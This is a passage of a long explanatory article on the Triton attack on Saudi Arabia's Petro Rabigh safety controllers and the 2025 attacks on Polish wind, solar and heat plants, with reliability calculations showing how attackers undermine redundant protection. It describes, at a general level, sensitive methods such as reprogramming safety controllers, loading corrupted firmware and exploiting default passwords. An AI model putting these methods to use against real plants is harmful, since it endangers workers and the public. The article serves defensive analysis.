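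The attackers did not strictly need a companion attack, because they could have disabled the trips and waited for an ordinary fault. Dragos noted that Triton could have denied the plant its protection when it was needed, even without causing the dangerous condition itself. In the refinery example, with one demand every ten years and no working SIS, the expected time between unprotected events would fall from 14,000 years to ten. A real plant has many safety functions, so the first demand on any of them would probably come sooner. However, the attackers could not have chosen the date, and mechanical safeguards might still have worked.

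The attackers may also not have decided what to do. The implant could read memory as well as change it, and CISA describes Triton as a valuable tool for reconnaissance. The attackers may have wanted to study the safety program before writing a payload, or to keep their access for a future conflict. These possibilities would explain the missing payload without assuming that the attackers had already written one and kept it elsewhere.

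The attack could have caused serious harm because the refinery handled sulfur. US officials said in a report by Fortune (2022) that sulfur can cause an explosion if a plant doesn't control it properly.

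## Triton: two unexplained shutdowns and the investigation

The plant was Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, and Japan's Sumitomo Chemical founded it as a joint venture. The American news service E&E News identified the plant in March 2019, relying on unpublished documents and interviews with mostly anonymous sources. Triton shut down parts of the complex twice in the summer of 2017. After the first shutdown, engineers looked for broken equipment, found none and restarted the plant, which gave the attackers another two months.

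Much of what is publicly known about the second shutdown comes from Julian Gutmanis, an Australian industrial security specialist who led Aramco's investigation, according to E&E News. He described the shutdown at a conference in January 2019 and later to Jack Rhysider, who makes the podcast *Darknet Diaries*.

### June: one controller

Accounts differ on when the attackers arrived. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, told Rhysider that they broke into the company in 2014, went straight for the industrial networks, apparently studied the safety system and left, then came back in 2017 with malware made for it. The American prosecutors' account begins in May 2017. Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* summarises the charges, which allege that an intruder read old records on the refinery's historian, a server that stores process data.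 The intruder then allegedly used that server and stolen passwords to reach an engineering workstation connected to the safety controllers. Both accounts can be true if the prosecutors described only the second visit.

One Saturday evening in June, during Ramadan, a Triconex controller shut down part of the complex, although everything had seemed to be running normally. Saturday is part of the Saudi weekend, and only a skeleton crew was at work. Prosecutors say the intruder had installed an early version of Triton on the controller minutes before the shutdown.

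Accounts of what happened next conflict. E&E News reports that specialists from Schneider Electric ran tests at the plant, took the controller to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. In Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), Gutmanis gives a similar account, but says the company thought it had found and corrected a mechanical problem. Schneider Electric replied that it had not been on site. It said the plant's staff had removed the main processors and sent them to California, and that cutting the power had erased their memory. The laboratory could check only whether the processors worked, and the company sent them back after finding that they did.

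Gutmanis estimated that the plant restarted after about a week. The attackers ran their programs several more times between June and July.

### August: six controllers

At 7:43 p.m. on Friday 4 August the plant shut down again. One report of Gutmanis's talk gives the date as 7 August, but that was a Monday, and Gutmanis remembers a Friday night. E&E News writes that two emergency shutdown systems acted and that the malware had infected at least six controllers. Gutmanis says six controllers were infected and all of them shut down. The controllers protected equipment including the sulfur recovery unit and the burner management system, which supervises the plant's furnaces. A failure there could have released hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous and flammable gas.

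Engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. At Natanz, normal-looking screens had hidden a real rise in pressure. At Petro Rabigh the screens were probably correct, because no account describes a disturbance in the process. E&E News opens its story with the safety systems making a last effort to prevent a gas release and an explosion, which is hard to reconcile with its own description of a plant running normally. Bugs in the malware remain a likelier cause of the shutdown than a dangerous condition in the process.

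The staff soon had better clues than in June. Logs recorded changes to the controllers that nobody had authorised for a Friday night. The changes came from a computer on which someone had opened an unauthorised remote session. Even so, when the plant's managers asked Gutmanis to join a phone call, they described mechanical problems, said they needed a security analyst only as a precaution, and didn't mention the June shutdown. Gutmanis asked what had happened and, after hearing about the emergency shutdown and some odd logins, wanted to fly out.

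Gutmanis's team arrived a couple of weeks after the trip. The managers had already restarted the plant because keeping it idle cost too much, and a Saudi financial news site had reported on 14 August that a "brief outage" there was "solved". The team was therefore working in a running plant whose safety controllers it could not trust. Naser Aldossary, a team member, remembers walking outside and wondering whether the air was safe to breathe.

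The team first suspected an insider, since several contractors were working on site. It used the engineering software to compare the program in the controllers with the engineers' own copy, and some inputs and outputs didn't match. It then searched the engineering workstations for anything that had happened shortly before the shutdown. Aldossary found a folder named after the printer maker HP and asked the engineer in the next seat whether the plant had any HP printers. The plant had none. The team found Triton on the workstation and copied everything on the machine, including its memory.

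The firewall between the office and plant networks had logged both successful and failed connections. The team matched these records with the times files had appeared on the workstation, and traced the intruder to the company's remote access service and from there to somebody outside. The team had ruled out its original theory. When the team looked at the workstation again, the attack tools were gone, so without the copy it would have lost its main evidence.

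### Removing the intruders

Petro Rabigh's security staff changed passwords and began requiring a second login code sent by text message. According to E&E News, the intruders had already altered phone numbers in the company's contact lists and could capture the codes. Prosecutors say that several weeks after the August shutdown, an intruder got back into the office network and searched a file server for information on how the refinery had responded.

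Aramco's team could not count all the infections, let alone remove the intruders. Some of the infections came from unrelated malware that had been there for years. The company followed the team's advice and hired FireEye to take over the work.

Gutmanis complains that Schneider Electric received the team's findings and shared nothing in return. In CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019), he recalls first hearing the company's analysis at a public conference in January 2018. Schneider Electric says that an engineer reached the plant within four hours of the request for help, and that the customer then told the company to communicate only with FireEye. The delay could have mattered at other sites, because Gutmanis's employer had more than 170 plants of its own, some with Schneider Electric controllers, and was trying to find out whether the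 attackers had reached those too.

### What the June review missed

The June review covered mechanics and engineering but not security. Equipment failure was a sensible first guess, because fail-safe controllers trip when they break and nobody had yet publicly reported malware aimed at one. It became less convincing once the process turned out to be normal and the laboratory found no fault, because a trip is ordinarily caused by an abnormal process or a faulty controller.

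The bench tests didn't settle the matter, since an intermittent fault can disappear during testing. But a brief fault in one of the three processors should not have shut anything down. A more likely cause was something the processors shared, such as the power supply, the wiring or the program. A problem in any of these could have been accidental, but an engineer following this reasoning would have had to check whether somebody had changed the program.

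Other evidence may have been available. The table lists clues that investigators reported after August and how useful each would have been in June.

| Clue | Available in June? | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Key left in PROGRAM | Yes | Staff habit |
| Program differs from the engineers' copy | Perhaps, until the processors lost power | A change nobody wrote down |
| Strange files on the engineering workstation | Probably | A contractor's software |
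| Remote sessions from the office network | Yes, if the firewall was already keeping records | Remote maintenance |
| Antivirus warnings about a password-stealing tool | Unclear, as the reports give no date | Unrelated malware |
| A trip on a weekend evening | Yes | Coincidence |

None of these clues would have proved an attack. A random fault falls on a weekend two times in seven. According to Rhysider, the operators saw an alert about the key every day and cleared it. The remote sessions were the most promising clue, because investigators could have compared them with the time of the trip. If the prosecutors are right that the shutdown came within minutes of the installation, a search of the half hour before the shutdown would have been enough. Gutmanis's team used essentially this method in August.

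If Schneider Electric's account is correct, removing the controller's processors erased Triton's implant, which was the best evidence. Removing them was the usual way to handle suspect hardware. The processors then passed every test, and the controller would have worked normally once they were reinstalled, just as it would after a successful repair.

That explains why the laboratory found nothing, but not why nobody examined the workstation or the firewall records, which would not have been affected when the controller lost power. Gutmanis blames the manufacturer for an inadequate investigation. If the manufacturer had only a box of processors, the plant is more to blame, because its staff had access to everything else. Phil Neray of the security company CyberX saw a more general problem in that nobody had defined whether the office IT staff or the plant's engineers were responsible for making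 sure the security measures worked.

Gutmanis also says that Schneider Electric recommended moving the system to a more secure network design. This suggests that somebody had noticed a weakness in June but treated it as a general shortcoming rather than a possible cause of the trip. Gutmanis thought the recommendation was bad advice during an intrusion because the work could have exposed administrators' passwords to the attackers.

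The mistake led to a second outage at the company, which lasted about a week. The consequences could have been far worse, since the attackers had tailored the version of Triton they installed in August to the plant's controllers, and only another malfunction exposed it.

### Who was responsible

Investigators first considered Iran, which had an obvious motive. A group that security companies link to the Iranian government had also probed Petro Rabigh's networks. Marina Krotofil, who analysed the malware for FireEye, told Rhysider that they soon dropped the idea for lack of evidence.

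FireEye's *TRITON Attribution* (2018) instead names the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics (TsNIIKhM or CNIIHM), a state institute in Moscow. FireEye had "high confidence" that the institute supported the intrusion. Its evidence included an internet address registered to the institute, which someone had used for malicious activity supporting the intrusion and to read news coverage of Triton. FireEye also found an account used since at least 2013 to test whether antivirus programs would detect hacking tools. In 2017 the attackers had trouble running a tool on the victim's computers. The tool soon reappeared in the testing account, and the next day the attackers tried it again. A file tested there contained the nickname of a person whose social media profile listed the institute as an employer.

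FireEye added that the attackers' files appeared during working hours in Moscow's time zone. This is weak evidence, because Saudi Arabia is in the same time zone and anyone working the victim's hours would have left the same pattern. The internet address and the testing account are much stronger evidence, but they connect the institute to the intrusion, not directly to the malware that changed the safety controllers. FireEye acknowledged having no specific evidence on whether the institute had written Triton, but inferred from the institute's expertise that it could have. FireEye also withheld some evidence, so outsiders can't fully check its conclusion.

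Lee, who once worked at the US National Security Agency, declined to name a country. He argues that much of what private companies call high confidence would count as low or moderate in government, where analysts can also use intercepted communications and human sources. Some observers also struggled to see a Russian motive, since relations between Russia and Saudi Arabia were improving and King Salman visited Vladimir Putin two months after the discovery. Russia may have wanted a way to disrupt Saudi production in a future conflict, or just a place to practise.

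The US government has gone further than FireEye. In October 2020 the Treasury sanctioned the institute for building "customized tools that enabled the attack", as quoted by Threatpost. Russia called the sanctions illegitimate, according to iTnews' *US sanctions Russian institute linked to dangerous malware*. In March 2022 the Treasury Department's *Treasury Targets Sanctions Evasion Networks and Russian Technology Companies Enabling Putin's War* stated that the institute had developed Triton, but gave no new evidence for this claim. The announcement also extended the sanctions to the institute's director, his deputy and a programmer, Evgeny Gladkikh. The government may have had secret intelligence, but it can impose sanctions without proving its case at a trial.

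### The charges against Gladkikh

A grand jury in Washington indicted Gladkikh in June 2021, and prosecutors unsealed the charges on 24 March 2022. Prosecutors describe him as an employee of the institute's Applied Developments Center, which presented its work as research into threats to critical infrastructure. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* lists three counts: conspiracy to damage an energy facility, attempting to do so, and conspiracy to commit computer fraud. The first two each carry up to 20 years in prison. The indictment does not name the refinery, but Hart Energy notes that the British government placed it in Saudi Arabia.

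A grand jury hears the prosecution's case and decides whether it justifies a trial, and the department stressed in its announcement that defendants are presumed innocent. Vasquez (2022) reported in *U.S. indicts elite Russian hackers for energy blitz* that the State Department offered up to $10 million for information, so Gladkikh was evidently still at large when prosecutors unsealed the charges. Vasquez adds that the Biden administration published the indictment partly to warn the energy industry about Russia. The grand jury had approved the charges long before, but the administration had a political reason to publish them a month after the invasion of Ukraine.

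Some of the allegations have independent support. Gutmanis and Schneider Electric both describe incidents in June and August, and the responders found the malware themselves. Gladkikh's personal role has much less public support, because FireEye didn't name the person it had identified.

The allegation about intent is the hardest to assess. Prosecutors say the conspirators designed Triton to disable the safety systems while making them appear to operate normally, which would have let the group damage the refinery and injure people nearby. The malware's design suggests that they wanted this ability, but without the missing payload it is unclear whether they had decided to use it. Their return after the first shutdown suggests that they wanted more than an outage, but it is also consistent with testing a weapon. Gutmanis thinks the plant may have been a testing ground. Krotofil suspects that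 whoever wrote the code didn't clearly understand what it could do to people.

### After Petro Rabigh

Prosecutors also allege that between February and July 2018 the conspirators researched US refineries owned by one American company and tried unsuccessfully to break into its computers. FireEye had already published its first report on Triton by then, so public exposure had not stopped the group.

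In April 2019 FireEye announced that it had found the same attackers inside a second, unnamed critical infrastructure site. Trend Micro's *New Critical Infrastructure Facility Hit by Group Behind TRITON* says the attackers spent almost a year in the networks before reaching the workstation for the safety system, and showed little interest in stealing data. E&E News reported that year that the group had also begun to attack suppliers of industrial equipment, often with widely available tools. The Treasury later accused the institute of examining at least 20 American electric facilities for weaknesses in 2019, according to ExecutiveGov's *Treasury Orders Sanctions on Russian Research Institute Over Malware*. The Treasury did not say that the institute had broken into any of them. In March 2022 the FBI warned that the group was still targeting energy companies around the world.

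## Poland 2025: protective relays and controllers put out of action

On 29 December 2025, attackers disabled control equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms in Poland, and protective relays at two of them. They repeated much the same steps from site to site because similar equipment had the same default passwords, whereas the group behind Triton had tailored its malware to a single plant. That morning the attackers also stopped a turbine at a small heat and power plant, where staff at first blamed a contractor's mistake.

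Much of the public evidence is in the *Energy Sector Incident Report*, which CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, released in January 2026. The team compares the attacks to arson because the attackers demanded no ransom and only destroyed things. They struck during snowstorms, a few days after Christmas.

### What the attackers broke

A wind or solar farm sends its power to a substation, where a transformer raises the voltage to 110 kilovolts for the distribution grid. Usually nobody works at the substation, and the distribution company supervises it remotely through a controller called a remote terminal unit. The substation also has protective relays.

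The attackers entered each site through a device that served as both a firewall and the entry point for remote maintenance. Every device accepted logins from the internet without a second authentication step. The attackers reset them all on the day of the attack, which erased most of the logs, so CERT Polska could not establish how they had gained access to the devices. Some had gone unpatched for long periods. Companies in the industry also tend to reuse accounts and passwords, so one stolen password may have given access to several sites. SecurityWeek's *Default ICS Credentials Exploited in Destructive Attack on Polish Energy Facilities* reports that the firewalls had default passwords, but CERT Polska mentions default passwords only for equipment behind them.

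| Equipment | What the attackers did | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Hitachi controllers | Loaded corrupted firmware, so the controllers restarted endlessly | New password, signature check on firmware |
| Mikronika controllers | Deleted the files | New password |
| Hitachi protective relays (two cases) | Deleted files that the relays needed to start | The maker's recommended setup, which turns off the account they used |
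| Computers showing the substation's status | Wiped the data | New password |
| Devices linking serial equipment to the network | Reset them and made them unreachable | New password |

The farms kept generating power because the damaged controllers handled remote supervision, which the turbines and solar panels could run without. But the distribution companies could no longer monitor or control the sites. OMICRON's *Escalation of Cyber Sabotage* points out that in an emergency, grid operators may need to reduce a farm's output or disconnect it quickly.

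The attackers also had enough access to interrupt generation. Even so, CERT Polska reports that losing all 30 sites at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* puts the affected capacity at about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly 5% of the country's output. The same loss might have done more harm to a grid with less reserve capacity, and Dragos warns that similar access to more sites could let attackers disrupt operations.

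A senior minister said the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout, and the UK government said in *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. But Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the system was never at risk. The 500,000 figure seems to come from a heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly that many customers. The attackers tried to wipe the computers there, but security software stopped the wiper on more than 100 machines where it was already running. CERT Polska says the attackers aimed to destroy data at the plant, so it is unclear how the attack would have caused a blackout.

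### One weakness at many sites

Identical configuration works like a common-cause failure across a whole country. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of obtaining the password for any one of 30 sites. On average the attacker gets into three sites, whether each has its own password or all share one. But the chance of getting into all 30 is $0.1^{30}$, effectively zero, if the passwords are separate, and 10% if they are shared, with a 90% chance of getting into none. The owner of a single farm faces the same 10% risk either way, so only somebody responsible for the whole grid would have a reason to worry about the difference.

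Dragos, in comments quoted by SecurityWeek, thinks the attackers had mapped the configurations the sites shared and exploited them systematically. The corrupted firmware supports this, because it was labeled as a version that none of the sites was using, so the attackers had probably obtained a copy elsewhere and prepared it in advance. Mikronika, which made some of the controllers, says the attackers used only default passwords. Both can be right, since an attack on one type of controller takes some work to prepare but very little to repeat at the next site.

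The attackers had automated at least part of the destruction. Within a site, they worked through the devices in order of network address, and if an attempt failed, they skipped the remaining addresses in that part of the network. One device with a different password could therefore have spared several others.

Changing passwords helped at some sites, where the computers that displayed the substation's status no longer had the default password. The attackers tried to guess the new one, failed, and left those computers undamaged. At one wind farm, however, the attackers logged in to a cellular router even though the company that installed it had changed the password, and CERT Polska could not determine how they did it.

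Newer Hitachi firmware can check for the manufacturer's signature and reject firmware that lacks it. Only one of the four firmware versions in use at the farms was new enough to include this check, and the owners or installers had not switched it on for controllers running that version. Even if they had, the attackers might have bypassed it through a flaw that Hitachi fixed in a later version.

Hitachi Energy blamed "insufficient cyber-hygiene within the broader system environment", much as Schneider Electric had blamed the Saudi plant for not following its security advice. Owners and installers had left recommended safeguards off, but Hitachi had also delivered relays with a file transfer service switched on and controllers with the signature check switched off. An installer who keeps the factory settings will leave the same opening at every site. The American cybersecurity agency CISA,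 in an alert reproduced by Manufacturing Business Technology, advises owners to require suppliers to enforce password changes.

The damage was also hard to repair. According to Phil Tonkin of Dragos, engineers developed a way to restore the controllers, but some devices were too badly damaged to fix on site. Enough spares for ordinary breakdowns, which come one at a time, may be far too few when the same model fails at many sites on the same day.

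### The disabled relays

Most of the equipment the attackers damaged was for communication and remote control. Protective relays appear in only two cases on CERT Polska's list, which fits poorly with SecurityWeek's description of the main targets as systems for grid safety and stability monitoring. The attackers seem to have disabled whatever they could log in to. That made the relays an obvious choice, because this model combines protection with control functions.

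The small number of cases is not conclusive, because CERT Polska does not say how many sites had relays of this type with the account left open. A better argument is that the attackers did nothing to exploit the missing protection. There is no sign that they tried to cause an electrical fault or to switch a circuit back on while its relay was disabled, as Slowik believes the attackers in Ukraine intended in 2016. They also did not try to make the relays appear to work normally. A relay that has shut down and can't restart is much easier to notice than a Triconex controller that runs normally with an implant in its memory.

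Disabling the relays was still dangerous. If a short circuit had occurred on a line or transformer protected by one of them, that relay would not have ordered the breaker to open, and current would have kept flowing until another relay reacted. A backup relay further up the line usually acts later, giving the fault more time to damage equipment, and disconnects a larger part of the network. A backup at the same substation would have acted faster, but if it was the same model with the same account left open, the attackers could have disabled it too.

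A simple calculation gives an idea of the risk. Suppose that a circuit has one fault a year and that its relay fails to act on one fault in a thousand. The expected number of faults that the relay misses is 0.001 a year. If attackers disable the relay for three days, those days alone add

$$\frac{3}{365} \times 1 \approx 0.008$$

or about eight times as much as a normal year. The real figure could have been higher, because storms cause more faults and make it harder for crews to reach an unmanned substation. The distribution company had also lost contact with the sites, so its staff could not have seen the relay's failure on their screens or opened the breaker remotely.

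CERT Polska has not said what the disabled relays protected or how long they were out of service. No fault is known to have occurred during that time.

### The turbine stop that staff blamed on a contractor

At about 7 a.m. on the same day, a steam turbine and the process water treatment system stopped at a heat and power plant that supplies about 50,000 people. Contractors were doing maintenance there, and the plant's staff assumed that the contractors' engineers had made a mistake. The staff got the plant running again before customers lost heat or electricity, and reported the event to CERT Polska for information only.

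The team suspected an attack, mainly because it knew what had happened elsewhere that day. Proving the attack took more than three months, and the team published the result in August 2026 as CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

The attackers switched several Siemens controllers into a mode in which their programs do not run, then locked them with a password. These controllers ran the process, and CERT Polska describes no tampering with the plant's protection system. The attackers also made ten network devices unreachable, apparently to slow the repair.

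The contractor theory was reasonable at first, because an engineer working on a controller often has to stop it and might set a password. But a contractor was much less likely to have also cut off ten network devices on the same morning. Petro Rabigh's staff had made a similar mistake in June 2017, when they treated the first Triton shutdown as an equipment fault. The Polish plant at least told an outside team that could compare its failures with other incidents. CERT Polska now urges companies to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks.

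Staff reset the Siemens controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, which shortened the outage but destroyed evidence by erasing the controllers' logs. They began at about 7:30, but the attackers remained in the network until about 10:10 and could have interfered with the repairs.

Network logs led the investigators to another controller, a WAGO model with a built-in cellular modem, which the attackers had used to get in. The attackers had damaged it before leaving, and the laboratory could recover nothing from it. The investigators first guessed that the controller had been accessible from the internet, but address records ruled that out. They then learned that the modem's SIM card belonged to a private mobile network that the distribution company used to communicate with power sites.

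That network connected the heat plant to the wind farms. The attackers had gone from the firewall at one farm to the cellular router with the changed password, and from there into the private network. They began searching it on 18 December and found the WAGO controller, which still had its default password. The network's configuration let any device contact any other, so an intruder at a wind farm could reach the heat plant even though the two had no other connection. CERT Polska found that this configuration is common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad.

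The distribution company required its own system to communicate with the substations only through a serial protocol, to make it harder for an intruder to get from a substation into the company's network. But it had set no rules for administrative access to the routers, and the network did not isolate its customers from one another.

The attackers tried to log in to the heat plant's firewall with several account names, but failed, and failed again when they repeated the attempts three days later. One of the names was associated with a company that installs remote control systems at renewable energy sites. Presumably they hoped that the company had used the same account at the heat plant. They also failed to reach some of the plant's motor drives, probably because they had not studied them closely enough.

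The attackers reset the wind farm's router, but its outdated software kept the login history through the reset, which newer versions would have deleted. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* treats this history as the only reason investigators could reconstruct the attack. That may be too strong, because CERT Polska also had logs from the mobile operator and from the plant's own network.

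### Which Russian agency

Investigators disagree about which part of the Russian state was responsible. In January 2026, CERT Polska found that the servers and routers used in the attacks largely matched the infrastructure of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. This group had long spied on energy companies, but nobody had publicly linked it to a destructive attack.

ESET and Dragos instead attribute the attack, with only moderate confidence, to the military intelligence hackers suspected of the Ukrainian blackouts, Sandworm or the overlapping group Electrum. ESET bases its view on the wiper and on how the attackers distributed it, which resembled an attack in Ukraine. CERT Polska examined the same wiper and considered the similarities too general to identify the attackers. A different wiper, used against a manufacturing company that day, does not help identify them either, because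 a language model probably wrote most of it.

In July 2026 the British government and the European Union sided with CERT Polska and blamed Centre 16 of the Federal Security Service (FSB). According to Holyrood, Britain considers Centre 16 and Berserk Bear to be the same group. Neither statement gives technical evidence. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* notes that the month before, President Putin had dismissed European allegations of sabotage and cyberattacks as baseless.

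For the break-ins, the evidence for the FSB is stronger, because CERT Polska could examine the connections the attackers used, while ESET says it could not see how they first got in. ESET attributes only the wiper to Sandworm and says another group may have gained access for Sandworm, as it had seen happen in Ukraine in 2025. Both attributions could therefore be correct, though there is no direct evidence that the FSB and Sandworm worked together in Poland.

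CERT Polska named no attacker in its August report on the smaller heat plant. But the intruders were very probably the same people who attacked the other sites, because they came in through one of the wind farms and disabled network devices in the same way. In July, the European Union's *Cyber / Russia* had accused Centre 16 of sabotaging Polish "combined heating and power plants", in the plural.

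## Why calculated reliability did not hold against attackers

The attackers in Poland accomplished a lot using default passwords, while the Natanz attackers needed a detailed description of one enrichment plant. In both cases the reliability formulas were sound, but the attackers changed conditions that the formulas treat as fixed, such as whether sensor readings are genuine or whether two devices fail independently.

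The table's row on false data injection describes simulations. The row on Ukraine gives the assumption that would have failed if the attack on the relays had worked.

| Case | Protection involved | Assumption that failed | What operators saw | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora test, 2007 | Protective relays near a generator | Harmful events do not fall within the relays' delays by design | No effect on the surrounding grid | Nothing; the team went on until the engine was beyond repair |
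| Stuxnet, first version | Cascade protection system at Natanz | Sensors err but do not deceive | The same 21 seconds of normal readings | The attackers' own pressure and time limits |
| Stuxnet, second version | None directly (it attacked the rotor drives) | Demands arrive at a stable rate | Rotor speeds frozen at normal values | Short attacks, working isolation valves, spare centrifuges |
| False data injection | Error check on grid meter readings | Wrong readings do not agree with one another | A consistent but false picture of the grid | Spare capacity on the lines |
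| Ukraine, 2016 | Four protective relays | Relays do not fail together just when crews need them | Wiped computers | Reversed network addresses, switching by hand |
| Triton, 2017 | Safety controllers | The program stays as tested | Normal screens, then an unexplained trip | Bugs in the malware, fail-safe controllers |
| Poland, 2025 | Relays in two cases, controllers at 30 or more sites | Sites fail independently | Loss of contact with the sites | Farms that could run unsupervised, reserve capacity on the grid |

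Engineers can rely on only some of what the last column lists. They can't count on attackers to make a programming mistake, as happened in Ukraine, or to limit their own attack, as at Natanz.

### Four ways to defeat protection

Disabling a protective device takes the least skill, but whether that leaves the equipment running unprotected depends on how the device fails. A power line usually keeps running without protection when its relay fails, whereas the refinery's shut-off valve closes when the current stops. Dragos explains that a safety controller's output cards usually have their own firmware, so they can go to a safe state even if the main processors fail completely. An attacker who only disabled such a controller would probably cause a shutdown, which is expensive but far less dangerous than a plant running without protection.

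Reprogramming a safety controller gets around the controller's fault detection, because there is no fault to detect. The change can last until someone compares the program with a trusted copy or resets the controller, but it does no harm until a demand occurs, meaning that the plant needs the safety system to act.

False readings leave the controller and its program intact, and they affect every channel that uses the same data. They can also hide the demand from the staff, as they did at Natanz. Falsifying only what the staff see is easier. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), American agencies have been tracking a group that has attacked controllers at US facilities since at least March 2026 and that they believe is linked to Iran. The group manipulated the data on operators' displays without exploiting any software flaw.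 Changing the displays alone wouldn't stop an automatic trip, because a protection system doesn't take its readings from them.

The fourth way is to use the protective equipment to do the damage. The Aurora team did this with a breaker, and the attackers at Natanz did it with isolation valves. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is irrelevant because those valves acted when the controller commanded them to. The attacker doesn't have to cause a separate demand either. But the method works only where the protective action can cause harm. Disconnecting and reconnecting a generator can, but closing a refinery's feed valve hardly can.

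### The refinery example with an attacker

In the original calculation, three voting channels with a 5% share of common-cause failures left 0.00007 unprotected events a year, or one in 14,000 years. Suppose, for illustration, that there is also a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that someone both disables the protection and causes the demand:

$$0.00007 + 0.001 \approx 0.00107$$

The attack adds about 14 times as much risk as all the random failures, and the expected interval falls to about 930 years. With a single channel, the total is $0.00088 + 0.001 = 0.00188$, or one event in 530 years. Going from one channel to three cuts the random risk about twelvefold but the total risk by only about 43%, because an intruder who can change one processor's program can change all three. If the equipment never failed at random, the expected interval would rise only from 930 years to 1,000.

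The result depends heavily on the assumed chance of an attack:

| Yearly chance of an attack | One channel (years between events) | Three channels (years between events) | Risk removed by the extra channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,100 | 14,000 | 92% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,100 | 12,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 5,800 | 82% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 530 | 930 | 43% |
| 1 in 100 | 92 | 99 | 7% |

An attacker also changes how much a second layer of protection helps. In the original example, a relief valve with a PFD of 0.01 made unprotected events a hundred times rarer. A spring-loaded valve with no network connection would still do so, lengthening the interval between these events from 930 years to about 93,000. But if the second layer were electronic, with the same PFD and on the same network as the first, the same intruder would disable both, and the interval would be only roughly 1,000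 years.

### Can anyone estimate the chance of an attack?

Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, argued against relying on such figures in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* (2008). Methods for prioritizing the protection of American infrastructure used the formula in the title, which multiplies the chance of an attack by the chance that it succeeds and by the harm it would do. Cox objected that the formula ignores possible correlations between the three factors, and that the numbers people put into it are subjective and ambiguous. The results also can't simply be added up across sites, because securing one refinery may divert the attacker to another.

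Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that an intruder disables the refinery's protection and a 1% chance that an intruder causes a demand on it. If the two events are independent, the chance of both in the same year is 1 in 10,000, but if the same intruder always does both, the chance is 100 times higher, or 1 in 100.

Brown and Cox also objected, in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), that attackers act on their own information and may know more than the defender. Someone inside the network at Petro Rabigh could discover that the controllers would accept a new program, while a manager estimating the risk from an office might have assumed that staff had locked the key away as the manual required.

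Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended probabilities as one useful tool among several in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). Their argument is partly practical, since governments have to divide a limited budget somehow and no single method works well for terrorism. Tantawy and colleagues take a similar position on industrial plants. They add cyberattacks to the standard formula so that engineers can compare the benefits of more reliable equipment and better security.

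For many decisions, a plant's owner needs only a rough estimate of the chance of an attack. In the refinery example, attacks and random failures contribute equally when that chance is 1 in 14,000 a year, so the owner needs to know only whether the true chance is well above or well below that. Even this is hard to estimate, because there are plenty of data on attempts and almost none on harmful attacks. According to Help Net Security, the company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial controllers in 70 countries between September and November 2025. The attempts to change data all came from one machine. Nobody knows how many such probes it takes to produce one serious attack.

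Another estimate starts from the lack of known disasters. Suppose 20,000 plants have run safety instrumented systems (SIS) for ten years, or 200,000 plant-years. There is no public case of an attacker disabling an SIS and then causing the dangerous condition it was meant to handle. If attacks struck at random and all plants were alike, this record would put the yearly chance of such an attack below 1 in 67,000 per plant, with 95% confidence. By that estimate, 1 in 1,000 is much too high for an average plant, and redundant channels are still well worth buying.

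But attackers choose their targets, so the average is a poor guide for a plant that a government has picked. By August 2017, intruders at Petro Rabigh had control of six safety controllers, and they were discovered only because of a malfunction. Attacks also do not arrive at a steady rate. In Poland, 30 sites were attacked on the same day. A figure like 1 in 1,000 is useful for finding out what a design depends on, but adding it to a certified PFD as if somebody had measured it would be misleading.

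### What the attackers needed to know

| Case | Access | Knowledge of the equipment | Knowledge of the physical process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | A relay controlling the right breaker | How to open and close the breaker | When a reconnection would twist the shaft |
| Stuxnet, first version | Engineers' computers | Siemens controllers, in depth | Valves, stages and pressures of one plant |
| Stuxnet, second version | Contractors' computers | Siemens controllers and two makes of converter | Speeds that would break an IR-1 rotor |
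| False data injection | From four meters to several hundred | How to alter readings before the control centre uses them | A model of the grid |
| Ukraine, 2016 | The control network, through stolen passwords | Four communication standards, an old flaw in the relays | Little evident |
| Triton | An engineering workstation, with the key in PROGRAM | An unpublished message format, a firmware flaw | None evident |
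| Poland | Devices open to the internet, default passwords | How to load firmware and delete files | None evident |

Machinery broke, or probably broke, only in the Aurora and Stuxnet cases, where people had worked out the physics beforehand. Later attackers cut power, stopped plants and ruined controllers, but no public account shows that they wrecked the machinery those controllers ran.

More recent incidents fit this pattern. Help Net Security, drawing on a review by the security company Kaspersky of about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, describes one at an Israeli food producer. An intruder who understood refrigeration changed valve settings in the cooling system, and liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system.

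The developers of ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, got much less far. They finished the part that spreads on USB sticks but never wrote a working version of the part that was supposed to affect the water. A mistake in the code that checks for the intended target also makes the malware delete itself.

Dragos concluded in 2017 that Triton was "not a highly scalable attack", because an attacker would need new logic for every plant. To attack another make of controller, the attacker would also have to rework the part of the malware that finds the right place in memory, which Dragos expected to take the most effort.

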